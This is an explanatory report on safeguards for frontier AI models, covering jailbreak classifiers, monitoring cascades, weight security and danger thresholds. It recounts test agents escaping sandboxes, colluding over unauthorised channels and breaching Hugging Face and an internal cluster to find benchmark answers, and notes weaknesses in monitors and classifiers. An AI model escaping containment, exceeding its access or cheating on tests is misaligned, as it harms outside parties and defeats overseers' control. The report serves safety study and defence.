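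The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks. Without classifiers, 86% of these attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of real users' conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, the bounty hunters never attacked this version. They spent their many hours on the earlier system, which was too strict to sell.

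Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model but warn that it is only an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a person may find missing answers in other sources.

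They also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the prompts from the bounty programme. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The rate was probably this low because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, adding the classifier on requests reduced it to 2%, and adding the classifier on answers reduced it to 0.5%.

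The researchers found that a software error explained one report that had looked like a complete success. The system had kept sending text for a short while after the classifier flagged it. Testing the classifier on its own would not have revealed the error.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had found weaknesses in the earlier design. The classifier on answers had no access to the request, so it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. The researchers replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one that checks both together. It worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every conversation.

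Nearly all requests have nothing to do with weapons, and a crude check can clear most of them. Only the doubtful ones then go to the expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs *a* per request, the expensive one costs *b*, and a share *f* of requests goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

a + fb

In the first version, the initial check was a small model that used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute was therefore about 33% + 10%, or 43% of what running the larger model every time would take, and most of it went to the initial check. The next version replaced the small model with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the main model produces anyway, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 5.5%.

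The cheap probe can flag requests liberally because a false alarm leads only to a closer look by the better classifier. The system refused fewer than one in a hundred of the requests that the probe sent to the classifier. Running the checks in sequence saves money, but an attack that the probe clears never reaches the classifier, so an attacker does not have to get past both.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Serious flaws found per million test queries |
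|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computation, but that compares the final system with a single classifier that uses more computation than the older pair. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older pair added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system would add less than 1%. The final system wrongly refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% published in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues put the older pair's rate at 0.073%. These averages don't show that scientists are more likely to be wrongly refused, because the probe flagged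 harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did.

For requests that reach the second stage, the system combines the scores of the probe, which uses the model's internal activity, and the classifier, which uses text. This pair caught more attacks than two ordinary classifiers did, and its outputs were less correlated, even though the probe and all the classifiers had similar training data. The pair is a small practical example of the diversity that nuclear engineers ask for.

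The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found one serious flaw in the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries. A serious flaw was a jailbreak that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions, and no jailbreak got all eight. At the older system's rate, the testers would have expected 3.7 such flaws, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the version that used a small classifier first, they would have expected 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence about which of the two is safer. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

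### Access for vetted users

Some people have good reasons to make requests that the classifiers block. A vaccine researcher may need to discuss a pathogen's behavior in more detail than the developer would allow an anonymous user. Access rules let the developer consider who is asking, where they work and what they want to do, which no classifier can reliably infer from a request. The Frontier Model Forum describes giving verified medical researchers a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic allowed for such exemptions in the plan that accompanied its stricter safeguards in May 2025.

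The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes a tiered system for specialised tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify them. Verification takes time and staff, and it can shut out capable people who lack a recognised employer. It also does little against a trusted scientist with bad intentions or someone who steals a scientist's account, so the Forum suggests that developers require good security from users with enhanced access.

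Restricting access to a tool also gives less protection if outsiders can rebuild it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described experiments on whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information.

### Reviewing logs, closing accounts and sharing intelligence

If the person finds a jailbreak and gets an answer about the virus, the developer may still discover it afterwards, though too late to withhold the answer. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on stored conversations, where a slow check does not keep a user waiting. Reviewers can look across a whole history and notice a series of questions that seemed innocent one at a time. Human staff can judge cases the software can't classify reliably, as Microsoft's do for some flagged content on its Azure service, but they are slow and expensive.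 Keeping and reading logs also intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

The developer can still use what it learns to limit further harm. It can repair the weakness, end the session or close the account, and in severe cases tell the police. As calculated earlier, closing accounts helps mainly by making repeated attempts harder. This is much less effective if a banned user can open another account in minutes, so it depends on identity checks. Closing accounts can also cut off an innocent customer whose research looks suspicious.

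Threat intelligence extends this work beyond one account. Analysts study who is trying to misuse models and how, and developers share warnings with one another, with governments and with researchers. Someone banned by one company may move to a competitor, which would have no reason to suspect them without a warning. Sharing requires companies to reveal weaknesses to rivals and to handle personal information carefully. It helps least against a lone user who has never attracted attention, and a novice asking about a virus for the first time may be such a user.

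### How long experts need to get through

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. However, the expert time needed to get answers to biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. The attack on the earlier model was already public, while the later model required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

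Safeguards have improved unevenly. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Biology is among the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences. OpenAI, for example, has had AISI test its biological safeguards continually, not only before launches.

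Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle to an untrained person but a small one for an organised group. Attackers also need to do the work only once, because they can reuse or share a universal jailbreak until the developer finds and blocks it. How quickly the developer does so therefore matters as much as how many hours the attack took. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may make expert hours a less useful measure.

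A successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and 32% under the other. But AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

### When the weights are public

Most of these safeguards work only while requests pass through the developer's computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, the person asking about the virus can run the model privately or use a copy someone else has altered.

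| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Remains, but fine-tuning or supplied documents can weaken it |
| Refusal training | Remains at first, but users can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers | Users can switch them off |
| Vetting, logs and account closure | Do not reach private copies |
| Threat intelligence | Loses the developer's own view of how people use the model |

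Releasing a model's weights removes the safeguards developers rely on most. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of leading language models, and those models rely heavily on filtering during use. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers also cannot fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

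Safeguards for released models therefore depend heavily on data filtering, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats training data as important to making open models harder to tamper with. Researchers are also trying to make the weights themselves resist alteration. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, describes a method for genetic models that makes fine-tuning less effective at recovering restricted abilities. The review also covers controls on synthetic DNA and on the purchase of materials. These controls apply whichever model a person has used, so they are still an obstacle to someone who has learned about a virus from a model and wants to make it.

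### The case for publishing weights

The best argument for openly releasing a model is that it adds little to what attackers can already obtain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On that evidence, withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers very little.

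Publishing weights also has benefits that a closed service cannot match. Outside researchers can examine and modify the model, and control over the technology is less concentrated. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study the effect of removing data. People who download a model may also be unable to use it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that running and altering the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

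Each of these points has a limit. The comparison with existing models can justify every release in turn, because each new open model raises the baseline for the next. The need for computing power and skill offers less protection once a capable group strips a model's safeguards and shares the result, a danger the same framework acknowledges. The research benefits are real, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that reliable ways to defend open models have received less study than those for closed ones.

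Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can restrict access to their abilities. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If that pattern holds, strong safeguards on a closed model delay wide access to its abilities by roughly half a year. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix software, strengthen other protections and put the same abilities to good use.

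A developer considering open release has to assess how dangerous attackers could make the model, by fine-tuning it for harm and measuring the result. The Singapore Consensus says it remains unclear how to estimate this worst case rigorously. The developer must still estimate it before release, because released weights cannot be taken back.

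## The safeguards against theft and against a model's own unauthorised actions

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to prevent their theft and guard against what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it. Filters on a public product don't help with either problem, because a thief doesn't need the product and a model in training isn't part of one yet.

### Harm before release

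Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Many of the tasks involve running code, so the model acts on real computers long before its safety training is complete. Developers then test it, often with some safeguards switched off to see the most it can do. After that, their own staff start using it, with access that no customer would get.

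Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company routinely gave its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as the models become more capable.

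OpenAI had provided for this in principle. The April 2025 version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two levels of dangerous ability. At the lower level, "High", the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At "Critical", it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. For hacking, OpenAI's reason is that a misaligned model could do serious damage without a malicious user. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models caused some damage of this kind.

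### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires the model to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of them. The company ran the test with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model that it never meant to release did most of what followed.

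The boundary between the test computers and the internet failed. Each agent was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. The agents got out and also shared discoveries through an unauthorised channel. They then searched other companies' systems for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents left after writing in their reasoning that the activity was unethical. Others had doubts but carried on when another agent told them to go ahead.

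At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI did release, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Other agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial* cites Hugging Face's finding of no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. The agents did much less harm than their access allowed, apparently because they were only looking for test answers.

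OpenAI ran the test without several of its safeguards, including the protections that surround its commercial products. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software to the same test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts, but was not running them on this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That probably somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because the company improved their ability to catch this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident.

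People missed warnings too. In late May, one internal team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed, because those in charge of the response did not understand what the earlier observations meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company did not connect the two until the next day.

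Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during tests. In evaluations by the UK's AISI, agents had live internet access but permission to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events identified in these evaluations involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the rest involved another company's models.

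### OpenAI's three safeguards

On 18 August, after pausing some of its training for two weeks, OpenAI described three safeguards for protecting models during development (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Alignment is meant to make a model less likely to attempt something harmful or unauthorised. Security measures limit what the model can reach if it does try. Monitoring is meant to detect the attempt so that staff can step in.

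An agent stuck on a task that has no solution, as many were in July, will report the problem and stop if its alignment training has worked. OpenAI now rewards models for doing this and is building training tasks that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If the agent looks for the answer elsewhere instead, a sound sandbox blocks the search. If the sandbox has an unknown flaw, a monitor may still catch the agent probing it. A sound sandbox also makes gaps in monitoring matter less.

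In August OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and for any software that could be compromised while handling a model's output. It also changed its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks, a principle nuclear engineers call independence. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing permissions, and started using its own models to attack these barriers continuously.

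OpenAI also expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. This would let the defences improve along with the models they guard, but both could then fail for the same reason. A monitor trained much like the model it watches may miss the same things, and in July agents adopted one another's goals. Security limits are less exposed to this problem if people or conventional software can check them without relying on a model's judgement.

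### The monitoring sequence

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages, as Anthropic's jailbreak filter does.

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. They examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
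3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system bringing the activity to light.
4. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two half-hours run one after the other, so an hour can pass between the system detecting a serious problem and anybody stopping it. That would have been fast enough in July, when the intrusion took days, but it may be too slow for a quicker attack. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

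The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, the staff on call let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the August rule, doubt about a top-priority alert is a reason to pause.

OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The system now covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI suspected had reached the Critical level, it covers every use with tools.

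OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, though this varies considerably between tasks. Anthropic's latest jailbreak filter appears to add less than 1%. The two systems do different jobs, and much of the gap presumably comes from how much OpenAI's investigators have to read. An agent may work for hours, and data theft can look like ordinary file handling until someone sees the steps together.

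The August document gives time limits and a compute overhead but no rates of misses or false alarms, so the formulas for combining safeguards can't be applied. Reading a model's reasoning also has a known weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. Detectors on internal activity and records of a model's actions are therefore important in their own right, since a log can show a forbidden connection whatever the model wrote beforehand.

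### What changed by November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the August arrangements to a model's whole life. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now counts four layers, because it treats the safeguards that block a dangerous request or action on the spot as a separate layer. It also defines three stages (research, internal use and public release), and a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

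The balance between the layers changes from stage to stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically.

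Staff can also stop a model by hand through a central system called Control Room, which cuts off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room itself goes down, the most advanced models in research also stop producing output.

The next stage, internal use, is riskier in some ways. OpenAI's employees use the model outside its isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Isolating the model much more would make it useless for their work. OpenAI therefore tests alignment beforehand, and its account of GPT-6 Astra's safety describes an evaluation that can block internal use. The company also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes down its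 intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without comment. When employees use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a reviewing program normally checks for risky actions and refers them back to the employee. Monitoring focuses particularly on confidential data leaving the company.

After public release, the model has more users, some of whom will want it to do harm, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and later investigation of accounts.

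On 20 September, an agent in training that was working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, well inside the August target, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. Nearly all of the delay in stopping the work came after the person had started checking, and if the alert was of the most serious kind, the delay was five times what the August rule allows. A 35-second switch would not have helped much, since it saves time only once somebody has decided to use it. The automatic stop doesn't wait for a human decision, but it interrupts some research when the monitor is wrong.

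OpenAI has also begun to open these arrangements to outside scrutiny. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

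### Security levels for model weights

The safeguards described so far depend on the model running on the developer's computers. Someone who steals the weights gets what RAND, an American research organisation, calls a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The developer may never find out because, as SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can copy the file without altering the original.

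The usual standard for protection against theft is the set of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that the defences would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
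| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A company cannot reach a security level by buying one strong product, because even an excellent firewall does little against a bribed employee. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report estimates how feasible each is for each class of attacker.

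Developers say that they cannot yet reach the highest levels of security. A company cannot simply lock the weights away, because a model is useful only while copies of it are running on large numbers of chips, and researchers need to alter and test it. Encryption helps protect stored copies, and OpenAI now encrypts the versions that it saves during Astra's training, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Lisa Thiergart said in her talk *Security* that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although she expected them to confine the weights to data centres eventually.

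An attacker at level 5 can also do things a company has little power to prevent by itself, such as recruiting its staff or tampering with equipment before it is delivered. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 security was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Strict security also slows research, so a company that adopts it alone risks falling behind competitors that don't.

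These levels were designed with human attackers in mind. The agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster in July were already inside the company's systems, so they were more like the insiders of level 3, except that they could find unknown flaws in software and work for days without stopping. The same network limits can keep a model from escaping and a thief from stealing its weights. This saves effort, but one flaw in those limits could expose a company to both escape and theft.

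Protecting the weights may not be enough to keep a dangerous ability from spreading. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and finds 44 ways to steal them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A competitor or a government that learns enough of it can train a comparable model without the original weights.

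## How a danger threshold is defined

To define a capability threshold, a developer works backwards from a harm to the ability that would make it more likely.

### From a harm to an ability

The developer chooses a harm and writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular actor, or the model itself, could cause it. The developer then identifies the step that stops most people now. The threshold is the level of ability at which a model would get them past that step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company frameworks and finds capability thresholds, informed by threat models, in nine of them.

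*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public examples. The harm is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, and the actor is a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose such actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so a model has the most room to improve their chances.

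An attacker who wanted to start an epidemic would have to identify a virus capable of causing one, acquire the laboratory skill to make it, and obtain materials and work for months without attracting attention. Righetti turned the last two obstacles into thresholds that testers could check. A model would cross them if a randomised trial showed that it enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts judged that the attack plans it helped to write were satisfactory.

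Righetti then estimated the effect of crossing both thresholds by multiplying the number of people able to make such a virus, the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the likely number of deaths. In this estimate, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The risk rises only sevenfold, although about eleven times as many people would have the ability, partly because most of them belong to groups that Righetti considered less likely to try. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.6% instead of 1.0%.

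### Finding the step that matters

Some invented numbers show why the choice of step matters. Suppose an attack requires planning, laboratory work and release, with success rates of 50%, 1% and 20%. Each rate assumes that the earlier steps have worked. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A model that made planning certain to succeed would only double the overall chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%, while one that raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 5% would increase the overall chance fivefold, to 0.5%. The threshold should therefore concern laboratory help, even if help with planning looks more alarming.

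*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing a biological threshold on how much a model helps with the practical and physical steps that come after planning an attack. Models already score near the maximum on some questions about planning a biological attack, but those later steps remain the main barrier.

A threat model can overstate how strong an obstacle is. If an attacker has two independent ways past it, and each works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Obstacles also weaken over time. Biological design software and automated laboratories, for example, may turn some practical problems into information problems that a model can help solve. A developer therefore has to keep checking which step is the hardest.

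Automated AI research doesn't fit this method, because nobody can yet trace a reliable path from it to a particular harm. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a threshold that a company would cross if its models improved at five times the past trend for at least three months. They derived it from two companies' own definitions. Progress at twice the normal pace for a year and at five times the normal pace for three months both produce twelve extra months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, represented about 2.7 times the normal pace by this measure. The warning comes late, however, because a model can speed up research only once it exists, and the results appear in its successors.

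### Four kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of computation used in training, and risk thresholds, which set a maximum probability for a given harm. Developers and governments can also set thresholds on how people use a model.

| Threshold | What it measures | How early it warns | How it can mislead |
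|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computation used in training | Before training starts | Training computation is a poor guide to danger, especially for specialised models |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | During or after training | Tests can miss abilities, and they leave out attackers' numbers and intentions |
| Use | Who can reach the model and what they do with it | Before release for access rules, afterwards for usage records | Users can evade identity checks, and records may reveal harm too late |
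| Risk | Probability of a given harm over a given period | Whenever someone can make a credible estimate | The estimate may be badly wrong, or a company may have shaded it |

Legislators have adopted compute thresholds because they are easy to check and a developer knows in advance whether a planned model will cross one. Koessler and colleagues recommend using them only to pick out models that need a closer look. Computation used after training also affects what a model can do. In one simulated attack on a company network, letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59%.

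*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a different filter that covers any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The cutoff rises automatically as the best systems improve. But a model trained on unusual data could score poorly on general tests and still be dangerous in one field.

**Capability thresholds** are more directly tied to the danger, but companies often word them vaguely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) accepts that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern about biological weapons, but says the phrase is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in April 2026, when it said that many models had already crossed its upper biological threshold if the threshold was read literally.

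Anterola and colleagues propose a more precise threshold for hacking, which a model crosses when it completes all 32 steps of a simulated network attack using no more than 100 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues added a statistical rule so that one lucky run would not decide the result, but under the rule as written, a single success is always enough.

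**Thresholds on use** take into account who may obtain a dangerous ability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), existing compute and capability thresholds hardly address this and instead govern what developers must do. Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, less than 1 for a model restricted to vetted users, and potentially more than 1 for published weights. The same model can therefore fall within a limit under one form of release and exceed it under another.

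**Risk thresholds** measure what people ultimately care about and can put different dangers on the same scale. Koessler and colleagues consider them the best basis for decisions in theory, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable for companies to depend on.

### From a tolerated risk to required safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to connect a risk threshold to everyday decisions. Campos and most of the other researchers work at SaferAI, which applies risk management to AI. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk it must not exceed. It then pairs a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, with a key control indicator, such as the level of security protecting the model's weights. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach its own set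 value too.

Any two of risk tolerance, model ability and safeguard strength determine the third. Given a tolerance and a level of ability, a risk model yields the minimum strength of the safeguards. Given a tolerance and the available safeguards, it yields the greatest ability the developer can allow. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in the second situation, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks. If a developer can't make its safeguards as strong as required, it must pause development until it can.

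In their example, which they label fictional, a model scoring 60% on the hacking test Cybench would require security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models scored about 93%.

The three-step attack shows how the calculation works. Suppose ten groups attempt it each year, and the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. (These numbers are invented.) The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is

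10 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.04

That is one every 25 years on average. If the risk tolerance is 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one in a thousand years, then the share of the increase that safeguards must remove is

1 − 0.001/0.04 = 0.975, or 97.5%

A filter that blocks 97.5% of harmful requests may not be enough, because attackers can try again. The danger depends on how much the model still helps them after they have tried to get around the safeguards.

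None of the inputs is likely to be known precisely. The table shows the required reduction when one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same.

| Input | Original value | Reduction needed if ten times lower | Reduction needed if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 75% | 99.75% |
| Rise in the success rate | 0.4 percentage points | 75% | 99.75% |
| Tolerated extra attacks a year | 0.001 | 99.75% | 75% |

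Safeguards could let through 25% of the increase in the easiest of these cases, but only 0.25% in the hardest. Errors in the number of attempts and in the rise in success can also combine. If both are ten times lower, the model adds only 0.0004 attacks a year and needs no safeguards to stay within the limit. If both are ten times higher, it adds four attacks a year, and safeguards must remove 99.975% of them.

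A model can also increase risk in more than one way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between making attacks more likely to succeed, increasing the number of attacks, and enabling attacks on bigger, better-defended targets. If the model in the example also doubled the number of attempts, the extra attacks would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 a year, and the required reduction would rise to 98.9%.

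Researchers have begun to replace single guesses with ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts how a given test score would change each part of a threat model. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk each time, which shows how widely the estimate varies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different events so that evidence about one event can update the probabilities of the others.

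### An attempt with real data

Anterola and colleagues have tried a similar calculation for hacking. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. This estimate does not account for the model's help to defenders. To keep the increase below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

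This estimate is much less certain than it looks. It assumes that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As the assumed cost rises across that range, the permitted exposure falls from about 7.4% to 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues also chose many of the other inputs themselves, including how much each form of release changes exposure.

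The estimate also leaves out defenders, which matters because about 73% of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, against which automated defences are probably strongest. If defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues therefore conclude only that the harm from unrestricted public access would exceed the $1 billion limit, and they treat the 1.5% figure as a target for auditors to investigate. Even the conclusion about public access depends on their guesses about how attackers would use the model.

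### What to compare the risk with

The worked example counts only the harm that the model adds, which is called marginal risk. Without the model, ten groups, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would already carry out an average of 0.01 successful attacks a year, ten times the increase allowed in the example. A developer can't reasonably be held to a limit that would be exceeded even without its model.

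The comparison still needs a fixed starting point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. As with open-weight releases, if the baseline moves up each time, the total risk can grow even though no single model appears to add much. Suppose ten successive models each add 0.001 more attacks a year than the one before. Each stays within the limit, but together they raise the risk from 0.01 to 0.02 attacks a year.

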